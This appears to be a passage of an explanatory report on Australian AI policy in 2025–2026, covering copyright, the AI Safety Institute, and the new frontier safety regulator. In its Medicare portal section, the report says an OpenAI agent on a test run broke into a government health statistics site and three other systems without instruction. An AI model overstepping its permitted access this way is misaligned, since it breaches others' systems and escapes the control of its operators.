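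- **Online safety and work.** In July 2026 the government outlined a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to design their products for safety, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities*. The same package covered workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions, as Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, noted. The government reached a deal on the duty of care on 24 November, during the Senate negotiations that Remeikis (2026), in *Bowen says transition away from fossil fuels “is happening”*, followed.

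The privacy bill also appears to match the Commission's final report, which recommended a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, but here the Commission seems to have moved towards the government. In August 2025 the Commission had instead proposed an alternative way for businesses to comply with the Privacy Act. The government had been working from its own review of the Act since 2023.

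Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, described the result as "a series of AI obligations, each on its own timetable". Neely warned directors that such a regime "never feels urgent", because each measure looks narrow by itself. The gaps could also seem narrow and never urgent. For example, none of the three completed reviews covered discrimination law, for which Treasury had pointed to separate statutes. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A job applicant may then learn that an employer uses software to screen CVs, but not why she was rejected.

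### The exception for copyright

AI developers need a licence to train models on copyrighted works in Australia. In its interim report, the Commission asked whether the country should adopt a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for training without a licence. The Commission did not recommend the exception, but Davis and colleagues read the copyright section as a proposal that would weaken protection for creators. The government ruled the exception out before it released the Plan, and in the Plan it said the decision provided "certainty to Australian creators and media workers".

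In its final report the Commission advised against changing copyright law for now, although it thought the law made Australia a less attractive place to train AI. Developers could buy licences for news archives and books, but they could not feasibly license the hundreds of millions of websites that supply most of the training material for large language models. However, licensing markets were growing, and overseas courts had not yet decided how much copying their own laws allowed. If those courts took a strict view, Australia might become relatively more attractive without changing its own law.

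The Commission therefore recommended that the government monitor licensing of open web material, creators' royalty income and the overseas rulings for three years. If the problems remained, the government could set up an independent review. This was closer to the government's position than the August question had been, but ministers had ruled out a particular exception, whereas the Commission wanted to leave open the option of changing copyright law later.

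The copyright decision is a useful test of the Commission's influence. On both copyright and the guardrails, the Commission worried that legal restrictions would hold back AI in Australia. Ministers took the course it favoured on the guardrails but rejected the copyright exception it had floated. One explanation is that they judged each issue by who stood to lose, and that creators had more to lose from an exception than technology companies had to gain. Another is that they preferred to leave existing law largely alone, which would explain both decisions without any influence from the Commission. The comparison is limited because the Commission never recommended the exception.

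Copyright reform remained unresolved in July 2026, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), and the government was signalling that creators should keep control over the use and value of their work in AI training. The Attorney-General's Department had been consulting a Copyright and AI Reference Group on possible updates to the law.

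## The AI Safety Institute and the 2026 decision to add a regulator

The Plan left each field's regulators to deal with the harms AI causes in that field. The government created the AI Safety Institute to examine the models themselves. Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before they released the Plan. The Plan gave it $29.9 million and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

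The Institute tests models for what the Plan calls "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and from how its developer built and trained it. A model that can help write malicious software poses such a risk, whoever uses it. The Institute also helps regulators with "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody puts a system to use, for example when a CV scanner rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.

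The Plan gave the Institute no power to demand access to a model, order changes to it or fine anyone. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), which announced the Institute, had suggested a stronger role, promising it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Without these powers, the Institute could ensure compliance only by passing its findings to a regulator that had them. The guardrails would have required developers to test their models, but the Institute does the testing itself and depends on companies for access.

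### The Institute's record

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the Institute to be operational in early 2026. By mid-year, according to its *About us* page, the Institute had technical specialists and memorandums of understanding with frontier AI developers, and was working with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence. Such memorandums are usually voluntary, so a company can largely decide how much to share. In July, Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, called the recent appointment of a general manager an important milestone, which suggests that the Institute was still being set up.

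Australia has also joined other countries in testing how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or create fraud and cyber risks. An agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out the steps of a task by itself. The Institute lists these tests as Australia's contributions, not specifically its own, and names no law that changed on its advice. Its public record is modest, but it was less than a year old.

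### Where the idea came from

The Commission's draft recommendations did not include the Institute. The two AI recommendations in the final report do not mention it either, although the Commission finished that report after the announcement.

The Productivity Commission's gap analyses do create work that would suit the AI Safety Institute. The Commission asked that each one consider "the additional risk of harm posed by AI" in a specific use. A consumer or privacy regulator may know its own law thoroughly but be unable to measure what a model can do. Ayres and Charlton had already said that the Institute would advise "where updates to legislation might be needed", so it could help find gaps as well as test models.

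The AI Safety Institute more likely grew out of Australia's international commitments. In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, in which governments at an AI summit in South Korea committed to advancing the science of AI safety. It was also a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up to improve the testing of advanced models. Both steps came before the Commission's inquiry. Australia announced its own institute about a year after joining the network.

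Safety groups had also campaigned for an institute. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on the government's cyber security bills, called for one that would "evaluate AI models and inform policymakers of pending capabilities and risks". The Institute's job is close to that description, but so is the work of institutes abroad. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) described how the charity helped organise a campaign called Australians for AI Safety. The government followed the Commission on the guardrails and gave the safety groups an institute, which would cost companies far less than the ten legal duties in the guardrails.

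### The prime minister's framework of July 2026

The Plan's policy was still in place in April 2026, when the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

In a speech in Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian AI Standards and a new Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. He planned to seek state and territory leaders' agreement in August and introduce a bill early in 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) described this as a reversal of the lighter approach that the Commission's interim report had favoured.

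The decision reversed course on AI-specific law but did little to restore the guardrails. The detailed obligations applied to data centre operators, who would have to underwrite new power supplies, generate more energy than they used, pay for their grid connections and minimise their water use. Albanese also promised artists and media companies control over the use of their work in AI training. Safety was less prominent. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) mentioned it alongside energy and water among the things companies would have to demonstrate under the standards.

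The Commission's last-resort rule was about harm from the use of AI, not data centres' demand for electricity, so the July framework could have left most of the Commission's advice unaffected. The safety priorities that ministers published a week later dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses customer data to set what each customer pays. The Australian Government said these priorities would "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts".

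### The Medicare portal incident

The incident that would make safety central had already happened when Albanese gave his speech, but the government did not know about it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run. OpenAI said that the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached patients' personal details. The agent also got into three other government systems.

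OpenAI learned of the incident in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to a generic public inbox. Albanese announced an investigation later that month at the United Nations in New York, White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Albanese said the incident's direct implications were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

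The incident exposed two possible gaps in existing law. The company had waited weeks to tell the government, and the review that followed recommended that ministers consider making such reports compulsory. It was also unclear whether anyone had committed an offence, because criminal liability usually depends on what a person did and intended, and the software had broken in without being instructed to. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

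The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several agencies, including the AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government published its 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It kept the full report secret, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Three recommendations bear directly on the gaps:

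- The government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents.
- It should explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses.
- The Attorney-General's Department should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that.

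Compulsory reporting had little opposition by then. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support it. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which ran the inquiry, went further in a letter to Albanese on 12 October, asking for independent experts to work inside the leading companies and report what they found. The committee also thought that companies should have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia.

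### The regulator and the standards

On the day the recommendations came out, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with "significant penalties" for breaches. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties. Companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
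2. identify and reduce the major risks of their models;
3. notify the government of cyber security incidents;
4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the notification duty would also cover misaligned behaviour. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and the regulator would impose the penalties. This fills a gap in the Plan, under which the Institute could test a model only with the company's cooperation. Companies may also treat the Institute differently, since what they show its researchers could lead to a fine. The review's recommended protections for disclosure would reduce that problem if they covered the Institute's work.

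None of this was law by the end of November, and the government still planned to introduce its bill in 2027. The duties might also change. The Guardian described them as obligations the government would consider. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the drafting.

The government also had not settled which companies count as "frontier" or how much they might be fined. Its documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability, so a model could stop qualifying as competitors improve, without becoming any less dangerous. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) quoted Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, who saw the proposed digital duty of care, with its maximum fine of $109.2 million, as a possible benchmark for penalties. That may be too little to deter the largest developers, but Shen also warned that companies could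 abandon a market as small as Australia's if the risk seemed too high.

Critics doubted that a regulator would be effective without other changes. The Australian Computer Society asked how the government would ensure that model testers were competent. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting the computing used for training. She named copyright licensing as the main barrier, an objection the Commission had also raised.

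The joint select committee delivered its final report soon afterwards, with more than 40 recommendations, which do not bind the government. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November, said the report discussed the proposed regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also wanted a mechanism to make companies pay creators whose work trains their models, whereas the Commission had preferred to monitor the market for three years. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee supported frontier training in Australia, subject to conditions.

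### How the standards differ from the guardrails

The standards revive several of the 2024 duties for a much smaller group of companies.

| Issue | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Standards announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of some or all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Security and risk management | Required | Required |
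| Outside checks | A conformity assessment, by an assessor not yet chosen | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
| Published commitments | An accountability process | Safety and security frameworks |
| Reporting incidents to the government | Not among the ten duties | Rapid notification |
| Rights for people affected by AI | Notice that AI is in use, and a way to challenge its results | None announced |
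| Enforcement | Undecided | A new regulator with financial penalties |

The guardrails would have imposed duties on employers who screen CVs with software, but the standards do not. The standards most closely resemble the part of the 2024 proposal that would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities.

The Commission's objections apply only partly to the new standards. It had worried that mandatory duties would discourage ordinary businesses from adopting AI, but the standards put no duties on businesses that only use AI. Its complaint about an undefined threshold for large models still holds, because the government has narrowed the category without defining it.

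### The standards and the last-resort rule

On a favourable reading, the standards satisfy the Commission's last-resort rule because the Medicare incident revealed a gap, a review examined it and the government proposed a law to fill it.

That reading works best for model testing. A general law against hacking applies after someone has hacked a system, but it gives the government no way to learn that a new model is unusually good at hacking. The Commission had accepted design rules for imported cars on similar grounds. The reading works less well for compulsory reporting, because Parliament could require any company to report when its software enters a government system without permission, whether or not the software uses AI. An AI-specific duty is easier to justify for misaligned behaviour that involves no break-in, such as a model deceiving its developer during a test.

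However, the government did not follow the Commission's procedure, which called for gap analyses to be completed and published first. The Medicare review took about two months, concerned a single incident and remains mostly secret. It recommended that ministers "consider" compulsory reporting, and they promised to introduce it on the day they released the recommendations. They did not publish an explanation of why a technology-neutral law would have been inadequate. The rule also allowed AI-specific regulation "only for use cases of AI", whereas the standards apply to companies because of the models they build.

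Albanese announced mandatory standards eight weeks before OpenAI's email arrived, so the incident cannot explain his decision to pass an AI-specific law. It better explains why safety became so prominent in that law and why reporting is one of the duties. Its effect on the decision to add a regulator is less certain. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that the government was already consulting on frontier model safety by 6 October. By then, however, the government had known about the breach for almost four weeks.

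The Commission appears to have made no public comment on the regulator. The closest is Climate Control News' *Red tape warning* (2026), an article about regulation in general, in which the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, wrote that governments face "immense and immediate pressure" to respond when something goes wrong. It appeared on 17 September, before the public knew about the Medicare incident, so she was probably not referring to it. As evidence of excessive regulation, she cited a survey of company directors, whose boards spent 55% of their time on compliance in 2025, up from 24% a decade earlier. The frontier standards would add little to that figure for most Australian companies, because they do not develop frontier models.
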